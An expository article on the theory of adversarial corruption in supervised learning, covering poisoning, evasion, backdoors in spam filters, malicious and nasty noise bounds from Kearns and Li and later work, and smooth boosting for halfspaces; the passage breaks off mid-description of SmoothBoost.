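# Adversarial corruption of training data and of test inputs in supervised learning

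## Learning from examples and the two points at which an adversary can interfere

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns a rule for labelling things from labelled examples. An adversary who wants the rule to fail can tamper with the examples before the algorithm runs, which is called poisoning, or alter an input that the finished rule has to label, which is called a test-time attack or evasion. Theorists have worked on poisoning since 1985. Test-time attacks became a large experimental field only after 2013, when researchers found that barely visible changes to an image could change a neural network's answer.

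### A spam filter as a learning problem

A spam filter can represent each email as a list of n numbers, one for each word in a vocabulary. Each number is 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. Dividing every number by √n makes the list a point x in n-dimensional space, at distance at most 1 from the origin. The correct label c(x) is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The learning algorithm has to recover the function c, called the target. Emails are drawn at random from a distribution D, which gives the probability of each possible email and to which the algorithm has no direct access.

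A training example is a pair (x, c(x)), with x a random draw from D. The learning algorithm, or learner, receives m such examples and outputs a classifier h, a function that labels every possible message, old or new. The error of h is the chance that it mislabels a fresh one:

err(h) = Pr over x ∼ D of [ h(x) ≠ c(x) ]

A simple filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in the message and reports spam if the total exceeds a threshold b. The weights w and the threshold define a hyperplane, and the label h(x) = sign(w·x − b) depends on which side of it the message x falls. A classifier of this form is called a halfspace. If w has length 1, |w·x − b| is the distance from the message to the hyperplane. The margin γ is the smallest such distance over all clean examples, so a margin of 0.1 means a strip of width 0.1 on either side of the hyperplane contains no clean examples.

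In 1984, Leslie Valiant proposed *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning as the criterion for success. For every target in a given class, such as all halfspaces, and every distribution D, a PAC learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a classifier with error at most ε. The definition allows error ε because some kinds of message are too rare to show up in training, and failure probability δ because the whole sample might be unrepresentative.

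Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, give a short argument for why this is achievable when the class holds only N rules. The learner outputs any rule that agrees with all m examples. A rule with error above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Setting m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ) makes this last bound δ/N. There are fewer than N such bad rules, so the probability that any of them agrees with all m examples is below δ. For a million candidate filters, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, about 922 messages are enough.

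There are infinitely many halfspaces, so N can't be used for them. It is replaced by the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Lines in the plane can split three non-collinear points in all eight ways, but no set of four points can be split in all sixteen, so d = 3 for halfspaces in the plane. In n dimensions, d = n + 1. The number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to d.

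All of this assumes clean data. One wrong label can leave no rule in the class that fits every example, and then the procedure above has nothing to output. One could instead pick the rule with the fewest disagreements, but Angluin and Laird showed that this search is intractable in general. Practical learners therefore minimise a convex surrogate loss, a bowl-shaped function that replaces the count of mistakes and that an algorithm can descend without getting stuck. The hinge loss of a message with label y is max(0, 1 − y(w·x − b)), where w may now have any length; the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x − b))). A poisoner can exploit the difference between the surrogate loss and the count of mistakes. For example, a legitimate message with a score of +4 is only one mistake but contributes a hinge loss of 5.

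Learners also differ in what they may output. A proper learner for halfspaces must return a halfspace, while an improper learner may return something outside the class, such as a majority vote of seven halfspaces. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that when classifiers may answer at random, no learner restricted to mixtures of rules from the class can always reach the lowest possible error on adversarially corrupted data. The paper's algorithm for malicious noise mixes majority votes over at most seven rules.

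### Two games with different orders of play

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, describe attacks on a learning system as a game in which attacker and defender take turns. Both kinds of attack break the assumption that training data and test data come from the same distribution, but the turns come in a different order. Poisoning goes like this:

1. Chance draws a clean sample S of m examples.
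2. The adversary changes about ηm of them, in any way it likes, and so produces a corrupted sample S′.
3. The learner A receives S′, without any mark on the changed examples, and outputs h = A(S′).
4. A fresh, untouched message x arrives from D, and h labels it.

The adversary picks S′, within its budget, to maximise the ordinary error of the result:

err(A(S′)) = Pr over x ∼ D of [ A(S′)(x) ≠ c(x) ]

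With 10,000 training messages and η = 0.01, the adversary controls about 100 of them. It can do harm without controlling their labels. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" to users of a filter that retrains on recent mail. The spammer first sends the innocuous "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages contain the same words, so a filter based only on which words occur cannot tell them apart. Once the harmless message enters the training set with its correct label, the sales pitch is more likely to get through.

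In a test-time attack the learner has to commit itself before the adversary acts:

1. Chance draws a clean sample, and the learner outputs h.
2. A fresh message x arrives from D, with correct label c(x).
3. The adversary, who may know h in full, replaces x with any x′ at distance at most ρ from it.
4. The classifier labels x′, and the adversary wins if h(x′) ≠ c(x).

The quantity at stake is the robust error of the fixed classifier h:

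rob(h, ρ) = Pr over x ∼ D of [ some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ has h(x′) ≠ c(x) ]

Robust accuracy is one minus this. On the scale used here, adding or deleting k words moves a message by √(k/n), where n is the number of words in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, ρ = 0.02 allows up to four changes.

If h is a halfspace and the adversary can move a message in any direction, the best move is straight toward the hyperplane, which shifts w·x − b by ρ when w has length 1. A message is safe only if it lies on the correct side of the hyperplane and more than ρ away from it, so the robust error rob(h, ρ) is the probability that c(x)(w·x − b) ≤ ρ, ignoring ties on the boundary. A filter that mislabels 1% of ordinary mail can have a robust error of 30% if another 29% of mail lies on the correct side but within ρ of the hyperplane. A hyperplane that separates all mail correctly with margin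 γ > ρ has zero robust error.

Researchers do not all define robust error in this way. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, count a success for the adversary only if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), that is, if the classifier is wrong about the altered input itself. Other papers ask only whether the prediction changed, h(x′) ≠ h(x), and ignore the truth. For photographs the definitions usually agree, since a faint perturbation does not turn a cat into a dog. They come apart near the true boundary. Under the formula above even the target c has positive robust error if some mail lies within ρ of the boundary, while under the definition that Mahloujifar and colleagues prefer, c never errs. (A spammer who edits a message until it no longer advertises anything has not really evaded the filter.)

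The poisoner's budget allows it to change only a few examples, but in any way, while the evader's allows it to change every incoming message, but only slightly. The two attacks also differ in timing. A learner can inspect poisoned data before training on it and discard whatever seems suspicious, whereas a classifier is already fixed when a test-time attack occurs.

### Who corrupts the training data, and how

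Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, introduced the malicious model of noise a year after PAC learning. Its adversary was not necessarily a person. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, mention faulty teachers, unreliable transmission lines and failing hardware, and argue that such errors are too unpredictable for simple assumptions about them to be safe. Angluin and Laird proposed the milder random model in 1988. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, strengthened the malicious adversary. Targeted poisoning and backdoors come from computer security, where the attacker is a person with a purpose. The table sorts all five by knowledge, capability and goal, much as the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) does for poisoning attacks.

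| Kind of corruption | What the adversary sees | What it may change | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Nothing; the errors are pure chance | Each label flips independently with probability η < 1/2; inputs stay as they are | Nothing |
| Malicious noise | The target, the distribution, the learner's state and the examples so far, but not future draws | Input and label of each example that a coin with bias η selects | High error on fresh data |
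| Nasty noise | The target, the distribution, the learning algorithm and the whole clean sample | Input and label of examples it picks itself, about ηm in number | High error on fresh data |
| Targeted poisoning | The test input it is after, and often some of the training data or the model | A small share of the training examples, sometimes without control of their labels | A wrong answer on that one input |
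| Backdoor | Its own trigger; knowledge of the data and model varies | Some training examples, and later the test inputs that will carry the trigger | A chosen wrong answer whenever the trigger appears |

The gap between random and malicious noise is enormous, and a calculation by Angluin and Laird shows where it comes from. A randomly mislabelled sample contradicts a filter h in two cases: h is wrong and the label is right, or h is right and the label has flipped. The rate of contradiction is therefore

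err(h)(1 − η) + (1 − err(h))η = η + (1 − 2η) err(h)

The true rule disagrees with the noisy labels at the lowest rate, η, and every filter with error above ε exceeds that rate by more than ε(1 − 2η). Even at η = 0.4, with ε = 0.02, the difference is 0.004, which a large enough sample will reveal. Unlike random errors, which affect all rules alike, a malicious adversary's errors can all favour one particular wrong rule. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee error ε against such an adversary once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), which is just under 2% in this example.

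Malicious and nasty noise have nearly the same definition, but only a nasty adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. Suppose one training message in 200 is a fake invoice, and the filter can learn about fake invoices only from these. At η = 0.01, a nasty adversary can delete them all with half of the corruptions it is allowed. A malicious adversary can corrupt only examples selected at random, each with probability η, so it overwrites only about one fake invoice in a hundred. It can plant copies with the opposite label, even enough to outnumber the originals, but the contradiction then remains visible in the data.

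Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, studied how much the difference between the two kinds of noise matters for efficient (polynomial-time) learners. It matters little if the learner has to cope with every distribution. Any efficient learner of this kind that reaches error ε under malicious noise at rate η can be converted into one that reaches about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate, so an error of 2% becomes roughly 3% when η = 0.01. This is possible because deleting examples amounts to changing the distribution, and the learner must already handle any distribution. The difference can be much larger if the learner only has to work for one known distribution. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Blanc and colleagues constructed classes for which the tolerable rate of malicious noise exceeds the tolerable rate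 of nasty noise by an arbitrarily large factor. In their construction, the data hides a key. Malicious noise can in effect only erase bits of the key, because contradictions in the data show which bits are suspect, while nasty noise can flip bits undetected.

These noise models all measure damage by average error, so they are a poor guide to targeted poisoning. A filter with error 0.02 has met its PAC guarantee even if it is certain to misfile one particular email, because a single email has almost no weight under D. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) notes that an attacker who cares about only a single input has an easier job than an indiscriminate attacker, who must turn control of 1% of the training data into a 10% rise in test error.

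A backdoor extends the damage from one input to every input with a chosen mark, called the trigger. The spammer puts a phrase that ordinary mail never contains into messages that will enter the training set as legitimate. The learner gives its words strongly negative weights, and later any spam that includes the phrase scores below the threshold. Tests on clean mail don't reveal the backdoor, because the phrase never occurs there. In image recognition, attackers have used a bright sticker or a particular type of sunglasses as the trigger. The attacker has to act twice, planting the association before training and adding the trigger to an input afterwards. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

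## Kearns and Li: how much malicious error any learner can survive

No learner can guarantee error ε once the malicious noise rate η reaches ε/(1 + ε), however much time and data it has. Kearns and Li announced this theorem in 1988 and published the full version in 1993. Their proof constructs two possible targets, with an adversary for each, so that the training data look exactly the same in both cases. The learner can only guess which target is true. Kearns and Li call this technique the method of induced distributions because the target and the adversary together induce the distribution of the learner's examples.

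### Two targets that produce the same data

Kearns and Li use a version of PAC learning in which the learner requests positive examples (spam) and negative examples (legitimate mail) separately. Each kind has its own distribution, and the learner must reach error below ε on both. With probability η, the adversary answers a request with any message it likes.

Take two candidate rules. Under c₁, a message is spam if it contains the word "invoice". Under c₂, it is spam if it contains "watch". The proof needs only four messages:

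- u contains "invoice" but not "watch", so it is spam under c₁ and legitimate under c₂.
- v contains both words and is spam under either rule.
- w contains "watch" but not "invoice", so it is legitimate under c₁ and spam under c₂.
- x contains neither word and is legitimate under either rule.

Suppose first that c₁ is the true target. Let spam be v with probability 1 − ε and u with probability ε, and let legitimate mail be x with probability 1 − ε and w with probability ε. When the adversary can replace a piece of spam, it sends w labeled as spam, and when it can replace a legitimate message, it sends u labeled as legitimate. If c₂ is the true target, u and w swap roles, so the rare spam is w, the rare legitimate message is u, and the adversary sends u labeled as spam and w labeled as legitimate. The learner then receives each message with the following probabilities.

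| Message | Sent as spam, c₁ true | Sent as spam, c₂ true | Sent as legitimate, c₁ true | Sent as legitimate, c₂ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | (1 − η)ε | η | η | (1 − η)ε |
| v | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | 0 | 0 |
| w | η | (1 − η)ε | (1 − η)ε | η |
| x | 0 | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | (1 − η)(1 − ε) |

If (1 − η)ε = η, the two spam columns are identical, and so are the two legitimate columns. Solving for η gives η = ε/(1 + ε).

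For ε = 0.1 the critical rate is 1/11. If c₁ is true, genuine copies of u make up 10/11 × 1/10 = 1/11 of the reported spam, the adversary's copies of w make up another 1/11, and v accounts for the remaining 9/11. If c₂ is true, the copies of w are genuine and the adversary plants the copies of u, but the proportions are the same. With a billion examples, the learner could estimate these fractions very precisely but still could not tell which rule is true.

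The learner also can't find a classifier that is good enough under both rules. Whichever rule is true, u and w each have probability ε within their own kind of mail, so a classifier that gets either one wrong has an error of at least ε. Because c₁ and c₂ disagree about both messages, every classifier makes such a mistake under at least one of the rules. A learner that succeeds with probability 1 − δ when c₁ is true behaves the same way when c₂ is true, and so fails with probability at least 1 − δ. If η is larger than 1/11, the adversary can pass on an honest example in a random share of its opportunities, which lowers the effective rate to 1/11.

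The proof needs only two rules in the class and four points on which the rules give all four possible pairs of labels. Nearly every class of interest has these, so the result is not specific to spam. Solving the theorem's bound for the error shows that the best error a learner can guarantee at noise rate η is η/(1 − η), which is just over 1% at η = 0.01.

### Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements

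A learner with unlimited computing time can come close to this limit. Kearns and Li prove that for η below ε/4 it is enough to find a rule that disagrees with at most a fraction ε/2 of the spam received and at most ε/2 of the legitimate mail. The true target passes this test with high probability, because it disagrees only with corrupted examples, which on average make up less than ε/4 of the data. A rule with error ε or more on spam disagrees with a random spam example with probability at least (1 − η)ε, which is more than 3ε/4, so with enough examples it is very unlikely to pass.

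For a class of N rules, their bound is (24/ε)(ln N + ln(2/δ)) examples of each kind. With a million candidate filters, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 4,600 spam and 4,600 legitimate messages. Fewer than 2.5% of these may be corrupted. Clean data would require about 184 messages in all.

The factor of four between ε/4 and the limit comes from looseness in this proof. In a very large sample from a single distribution D, the target disagrees with at most a fraction η of the examples, so the rule h with the fewest disagreements does too. But h disagrees with every clean example it gets wrong, and these make up a fraction (1 − η)err(h) of the sample. Hence (1 − η)err(h) ≤ η, or err(h) ≤ η/(1 − η), which matches the limit.

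The difficulty is finding h. Conjunctions, for example, are rules such as "spam if the message contains 'invoice' and 'urgent' but not 'meeting'". A conjunction can require, forbid or ignore each word in the vocabulary, so there are 3ⁿ conjunctions over n words, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for a vocabulary of only 100 words. Angluin and Laird had already shown that we should not expect an efficient way to find h in general.

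Kearns and Li show that even a clever learner cannot really avoid the search if it outputs rules from the class. From an efficient learner that tolerates malicious noise at rate ε/r, they build an efficient algorithm that finds a rule with at most 2r times the minimum number of disagreements (with one added to each count to handle zeros). Conversely, an efficient algorithm that gets within a factor r of the minimum yields a learner that tolerates rate ε/(8r). Learning under malicious noise and approximately minimising disagreements are therefore the same problem up to constant factors.

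### What efficient learners can tolerate

There is a generic way of making an efficient learner somewhat tolerant. Suppose that it needs m clean examples to reach error ε/8 with probability 1/2. If η is far below 1/m, a batch of m examples probably contains no corruption at all and the learner works as it stands. Kearns and Li raise the tolerable rate to order (ln m)/m by running the learner on many separate batches. Nearly all of the batches will contain corrupted examples, but a few will not:

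1. At η = (ln m)/m, a batch is entirely clean with probability (1 − η)^m, which is roughly 1/m.
2. A clean batch produces a good classifier at least half of the time.
3. After a number of runs polynomial in m, at least one of the resulting classifiers is very likely to be good.
4. The learner tests all of the classifiers on fresh examples, which are also noisy, and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. This step works as long as η is at most ε/8.

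For m = 1,000, the tolerable rate of malicious error rises from below 0.1% to about 0.7%. But only about one batch in a thousand is clean, so the learner needs roughly 11,700 batches, or 11.7 million examples, to reduce the chance that none of them yields a good classifier to 1 in 300.

Even on clean data, a learner needs at least on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension. The conversion can therefore tolerate an error rate of at most order (ε/d) ln(d/ε). For conjunctions over 10,000 words and ε = 0.1, that is about 0.01%, ignoring constants, compared with the limit of 9% for a learner with unlimited time.

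Part of this gap may be unavoidable. Kearns and Li show that an efficient learner for conjunctions with a much higher error tolerance would also solve set cover, an optimisation problem, better than any method they knew of. In set cover, one has n sets, each with a weight, and must find the collection with the lowest total weight that includes every element of a given list.

Each set stands for a word, and a collection of sets stands for the rule "spam if the message contains all of these words". Each element on the list gets a legitimate message that contains every word except those whose sets contain the element. A rule classifies this message correctly if the message lacks at least one of the rule's words, which happens exactly when at least one of the chosen sets contains the element. A rule that classifies all the legitimate messages correctly therefore corresponds to a collection that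 covers the whole list.

The spam examples take care of the prices. For each word, create a message that contains every word except that one, and let it turn up as spam with probability proportional to the price of the word's set. The rule misclassifies the messages that lack one of its own words, so it disagrees with the spam examples at a rate equal to the total price of its sets. (All remaining spam contains every word, so every rule of this kind gets it right.)

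Suppose the target is the conjunction given by the minimum-weight cover. The spam examples that contradict it serve as the adversary's corruptions, and their rate η equals the weight of that cover. If ε is set to rη, a learner that tolerates noise at rate ε/r must output a rule with error below rη, which Kearns and Li turn into a cover with at most 2r times the minimum weight. The best efficient method they knew was greedy, and its covers can exceed the minimum weight by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of elements. An efficient learner that tolerated noise at rate ε/10 for any vocabulary size would therefore have been a breakthrough on set cover. The argument applies only to learners that output a conjunction, so improper learners, which can output other kinds of rules, might still tolerate that much noise efficiently.

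Kearns and Li adapt the greedy method into a learner that adds one word at a time, choosing the word that wrongly rejects the least spam for each additional legitimate message it rules out. It stops once the rule correctly classifies all but a small fraction of the legitimate mail. If the true rule has only s words, the tolerable rate is of order ε/s, divided by the logarithm of (s log n)/ε, so long lists of irrelevant words reduce this rate very little.

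For some classes, requiring the learner to be efficient reduces the noise it can tolerate by only a constant factor. One example is the class of symmetric functions, which depend on how many of the n words a message contains but not on which ones. For each possible count, Kearns and Li's learner predicts whichever label, spam or legitimate, was more common among the training messages with that count. It tolerates noise rates up to ε/8 and needs at most a constant factor more data than learning without noise.

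Comparing the two tallies is essential. If the learner receives only spam, the tolerable rate for symmetric functions drops below ε/(n − 1). The same bound applies to conjunctions, and the proof again uses induced distributions, this time with t candidate targets and t messages u₁, …, u_t. Target j accepts all of these messages except u_j. Real spam is a filler message with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise one of the t − 1 accepted messages, each with probability ε/(t − 1). The adversary inserts u_j just often enough to make it as common as the others, which requires an error rate of only η = (1 − η)ε/(t − 1).

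The learner then receives t equally common messages, one of which is planted, and cannot identify the planted one. Rejecting them all would give it an error of ε on spam, so it must accept some. But the legitimate mail may consist entirely of u_j, and accepting u_j would then give an error of 100% on legitimate mail. The proof requires δ to be at most 1/t, since otherwise the learner could succeed by guessing. For conjunctions, t can be as large as n. With 10,000 words and ε = 0.1, one corrupted example in 100,000 is enough to defeat every learner that uses only spam. Valiant's 1985 algorithm for conjunctions, which uses only positive examples, tolerates a rate of order ε/n, and no learner of that type can do much better.

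### Why random label errors are so much milder

The planted message u_j is a legitimate message labelled as spam, which random mislabelling could also produce. Learners that use only positive examples therefore have the same low limit under random classification noise. But learners that use both positive and negative examples can tolerate random noise at any rate below 1/2, and this is true even of many efficient learners.

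Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, traced this to a property that many algorithms share. They never need to look at individual examples, only at estimates of probabilities and averages over the data. Consider the average of g(x)·y, where y is the label and g(x) is, say, 1 if the message contains "invoice" and 0 otherwise. At noise rate η, the average over noisy labels ỹ is

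E[g(x)·ỹ] = (1 − 2η) E[g(x)·c(x)]

Noise shrinks every such average by the same factor, 1 − 2η, so the learner can correct for it by dividing by that factor. At η = 0.4 the factor is 0.2, and the same precision takes about 25 times as much data. Kearns proved that any class learnable from such estimates is also learnable under random classification noise.

This correction does not work against malicious noise. An adversary who replaces a fraction η of the examples can shift the average of any function with values between −1 and 1 by up to 2η, in whichever direction does the most damage. The adversary can also shift some averages and leave others unchanged.

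### How much data it takes near the limit, and what coin tosses gain

The theorem of Kearns and Li leaves open how many examples a learner needs when η is only slightly below ε/(1 + ε). Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999) proved in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* that every learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ = ε/(1 + ε) − η.

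The example with u and w explains the first term. Just below the limit, genuine copies of u are slightly more common among the reported spam than planted copies of w. Their frequencies are both close to ε and differ by (1 + ε)Δ. In a sample of m examples, the two counts differ by about Δm, while their random fluctuations are of order √(εm), so the difference becomes visible once m is of order ε/Δ².

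For d = 100, ε = 0.1 and noise one percentage point below the limit, the lower bound is 11,000 examples, ignoring constants. At a tenth of a point below the limit, it is 200,000. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also showed that choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements takes about dε/Δ² examples, which is 100,000 and 10 million respectively. For particular classes, they found algorithms that need only about as many examples as the lower bound. Minimising disagreements therefore reaches the optimal error eventually, but uses more examples than necessary.

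These limits apply to classifiers that always give the same answer to the same message. Kearns and Li remark that their results also hold for randomised classifiers, but randomising does help against the construction with u, v, w and x. A classifier that calls v spam and x legitimate, and tosses a fair coin for u and w, has an error of ε/2 on each kind of mail, whichever rule is true. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that the critical noise rate for randomised classifiers is 2ε/(1 + 2ε) instead of ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.1, it rises from 1/11 to 1/6.

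The lowest error that a randomised classifier can guarantee is ½·η/(1 − η), half of the deterministic limit. For a long time nobody knew how to reach it with a reasonable amount of data. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues reached it only with more examples than there are possible inputs. With a sample proportional to d, they got down to 6/7 of the deterministic limit, and they wrote that doing better did not look easy. Blanc settled the question in April 2026 with a learner that comes within α of the randomised limit using on the order of d/α² examples. The learner is also efficient, given a subroutine that minimises disagreements.

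Blanc's learner maintains a weighted mixture of rules from the class. In each round it runs the subroutine on suitably weighted examples to find the rule that would make its current answers look worst if that rule were the target, then moves some weight to it. About 1/α rounds are enough. The answers must favour the majority more strongly than the weights alone would. If rules with 60% of the weight label a message spam, the classifier must answer "spam" with a probability between 2/3 and 3/4. Drawing seven rules from the mixture and taking a majority vote exaggerates the majority by about the right amount, which is why the algorithm uses majority votes.

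Coin tosses matter only for inputs that occur often. Blanc shows that if no single input has much probability, a randomized filter can toss its coins once in advance and fix an answer for each input, with almost no loss of accuracy. So the exact figure ε/(1 + ε) depends on messages like u and w that recur often. If no single message makes up a noticeable share of the mail, even a deterministic filter can tolerate nearly twice as much noise.

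### When the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt

A malicious adversary cannot choose which examples it gets to corrupt. Kearns and Li suggested that their results would also hold against a stronger adversary that sees the whole sample and may alter a fixed fraction of it. Bshouty and colleagues formalized such an adversary as the nasty noise model and showed that no learner that outputs a deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below 2η, and that this bound is exact.

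An example with one frequent message shows the difference from malicious noise. Suppose a certain newsletter makes up a fraction p of all mail, and two possible targets disagree only on the newsletter's label. The adversary succeeds if correct and incorrect labels for the newsletter are equally common in the training data, because a learner that outputs a deterministic classifier then has to guess the label, and a wrong guess adds p to the classifier's error rate.

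A malicious adversary can't pick out and remove the correctly labelled copies, so they still make up (1 − η)p of the data. The adversary can match them with mislabelled copies only if (1 − η)p ≤ η, which means p can be at most η/(1 − η). A nasty adversary can relabel half of the copies, which corrupts a fraction p/2 of the sample, so p can be as large as 2η. At η = 0.01, the guaranteed damage is 1.01% with a malicious adversary and 2% with a nasty one.

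Minimising disagreements is again optimal for deterministic classifiers. The target disagrees with at most a fraction η of the corrupted sample, so the best-fitting rule does too. The corrupted sample differs from the clean one in at most a fraction η of the examples, so the chosen rule is wrong on at most 2η of the clean sample and, given enough data, on little more than 2η of future mail. Bshouty and colleagues proved that for any class of finite VC dimension, the number of examples needed is polynomial in the usual quantities and in 1/(ε − 2η). They also gave efficient algorithms for a fairly wide family of classes.

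If the learner classifies the newsletter by a coin toss, the error in this example falls from 2η to η. For two decades it was unclear whether a randomised learner could always do that well. Blanc proved that this depends on what the learner knows about D.

| Noise model | Best deterministic error | Best randomised error | Both at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | ½·η/(1 − η) | 1.01% and 0.51% |
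| Nasty, D unknown | 2η | 3η/2 | 2% and 1.5% |
| Nasty, D known | 2η | η | 2% and 1% |

The middle row comes from an adversary that uses each corruption both to remove a copy of one message and to add a mislabelled copy of another. Suppose that messages a and b each have probability η, and that all other mail consists of many rare messages. The adversary replaces almost all copies of message a with mislabelled copies of message b. The labels of message b are now evenly split, so the learner can do no better than guess, which adds η/2 to its error rate. The few remaining copies of message a carry the wrong label, and message a now looks like any of the rare messages. Because nearly all of those are labelled correctly, it is reasonable for the learner to trust the label on message a too, which adds another η to its error rate, for a total of 3η/2.

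A learner that knows D would detect that a has almost disappeared from the data. According to Blanc, a clean sample of unlabelled messages can replace a complete description of D, but it has to be somewhat larger than the labelled sample. A mail provider that trusts its archive but not its users' spam reports is in roughly this position.

### Whether nasty noise is harder for efficient learners

For learners with unlimited time, the errors under malicious and nasty noise differ by at most a small constant factor. For efficient learners that can handle every distribution, Blanc and colleagues convert error ε under malicious noise to roughly ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. Their conversion has to deal with two advantages of the nasty adversary.

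An adversary using nasty noise can delete clean data. If it deletes a fraction η, the learner still has error at most ε on the distribution that remains, but it may be wrong about everything deleted, so its total error is at most ε(1 − η) + η. Blanc's later results show that this bound can't be improved in general. If ε is the optimal randomised error for malicious noise, ½·η/(1 − η), the bound is η/2 + η = 3η/2, which is the optimum for nasty noise.

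The nasty adversary's other advantage is that it sees the complete sample before it acts. Here Blanc and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant, which shows that an adversary who sees the sample is essentially no stronger than one who must commit to a corrupted distribution in advance. Making a learner more reliable proved unexpectedly difficult. On clean data, one can run the learner on several batches and check the results on a batch held back from training. A nasty adversary can coordinate its corruptions across all the batches, including the one held back. Blanc and colleagues give an example in which this standard procedure fails, and they devised a replacement. As a result, two general methods for malicious noise now carry over to nasty noise: the (log m)/m conversion and Servedio's smooth boosting, which combines many weak rules without giving too much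 weight to any one example.

The deletion argument does not work if the learner only has to handle one fixed distribution, because the learner may fail on the distribution that remains. Blanc and colleagues showed that in this case the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large, assuming that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. For any factor r, they construct a class that is efficiently learnable to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but on which no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

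The class has two kinds of input. The labels of the first kind encode a long string of bits, with many inputs for each bit. The labels of the second kind come from a pseudorandom function whose key is computed from that string. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish these labels from random bits, so the learner has to recover the string to predict them.

Blanc and colleagues use only strings with few 1s. A nasty adversary can therefore relabel every 1 as a 0 by corrupting few examples, and the learner sees only zeros, whatever the string was. A malicious adversary can't relabel the original examples. It can only add examples with the opposite label, which makes a bit uncertain but does not reverse it. If it did this only to the 1s, the uncertain positions would reveal the string, so it has to obscure many of the 0s as well. The strings also belong to an error-correcting code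 that lets the learner work out a short list of candidates even when a large share of the bits is missing. The learner then uses the pseudorandom labels to identify the right candidate.

The learner recognises the missing bits by finding pairs of examples with the same input and opposite labels. The target gives each input only one label, so the adversary must have produced at least one example in each pair. Filling in a given number of missing bits is much easier than correcting the same number of wrong bits at unknown positions.

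Many learning algorithms discard this information. Adding a contradictory pair to the data gives every rule exactly one more disagreement, so the rule with the fewest disagreements stays the same. An algorithm that uses only averages of g(x)·y also ignores the pair, since the two examples cancel. For learners that ignore contradictory examples, Blanc and colleagues prove that the gap is at most a factor of two, even for a fixed distribution. An efficient learner of this type that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2.

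The factor of two arises because a malicious adversary needs two corruptions to imitate a replacement that a nasty adversary makes with one. It adds a copy of the original example with the opposite label, so that the learner ignores both, and then adds the new example. Again assuming one-way functions exist, Blanc and colleagues construct classes for which no conversion can improve on this factor. They describe the class behind the unlimited gap as artificial, and it is an open question whether paying attention to contradictions helps a learner on any natural class.

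## Long and Servedio's algorithm for learning halfspaces from corrupted data

Kearns and Li's method for making a fast learner tolerate malicious noise works for any class, but the noise rate it tolerates falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. Fast algorithms for halfspaces can tolerate more noise if the clean data have a margin γ. In 2003 Rocco Servedio achieved a rate of order εγ in any number of dimensions, and in 2011 he and Philip Long raised it to order εγ√log(1/γ).

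In both results the threshold is zero, so the target is sign(w·x), where w is a unit vector. Only clean examples have to satisfy the margin condition, so corrupted ones can lie anywhere in the unit ball, even on the hyperplane. The learner must run in time polynomial in n, 1/γ and 1/ε. The running example below has ε = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and n = 10,000.

### Boosting with a cap on the weights

Boosting combines many rules, each barely better than guessing, into an accurate classifier. In each round, a simple algorithm called a weak learner receives the training examples, with weights that add up to 1, and produces a rule. The rule's advantage is the amount by which its weighted accuracy exceeds 1/2. Before the next round, the booster shifts weight toward the examples that the rules so far have got wrong.

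The weak learner in Servedio's *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (2003) only computes z, the weighted average of the points yx, where each label y is ±1. Multiplying by y flips legitimate messages through the origin, so on clean data every yx lies at least γ to the spam side of the target hyperplane, and therefore z does too. The rule is h(x) = v·x, where v is z scaled to length 1. Its value lies between −1 and 1 and can be read as an instruction to answer "spam" with probability (1 + v·x)/2. The answer is right with average probability 1/2 + ‖z‖/2, which is at least 1/2 + γ/2, or 50.5% in the running example.

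AdaBoost, the best-known booster, increases an example's weight whenever a rule gets it wrong. It treats a piece of spam labelled as legitimate as a hard example, because nearly every useful rule gets it wrong, and the example's weight can grow each round until the weak learner is mostly fitting corrupted data. Servedio gives an example with a weak learner that works as long as at most 10% of the weight is on corrupted examples. If 1% of the m training examples are corrupted and the booster lets single examples reach weight 20/m, the corrupted share can rise to 20%, and the weak learner may fail. With a limit of 10/m, the corrupted share can't exceed 10%.

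A smooth booster enforces such a limit. Servedio's version, SmoothBoost, takes a desired error κ on the training set and a desired margin θ, and repeats three steps:

1. It gives each example a score, the sum of y·h(x) − θ over all rules h found so far.
2. It gives each example a raw weight of 1 if the score is negative and (1 − a)^(score/2) otherwise, where a is the weak learner's advantage.
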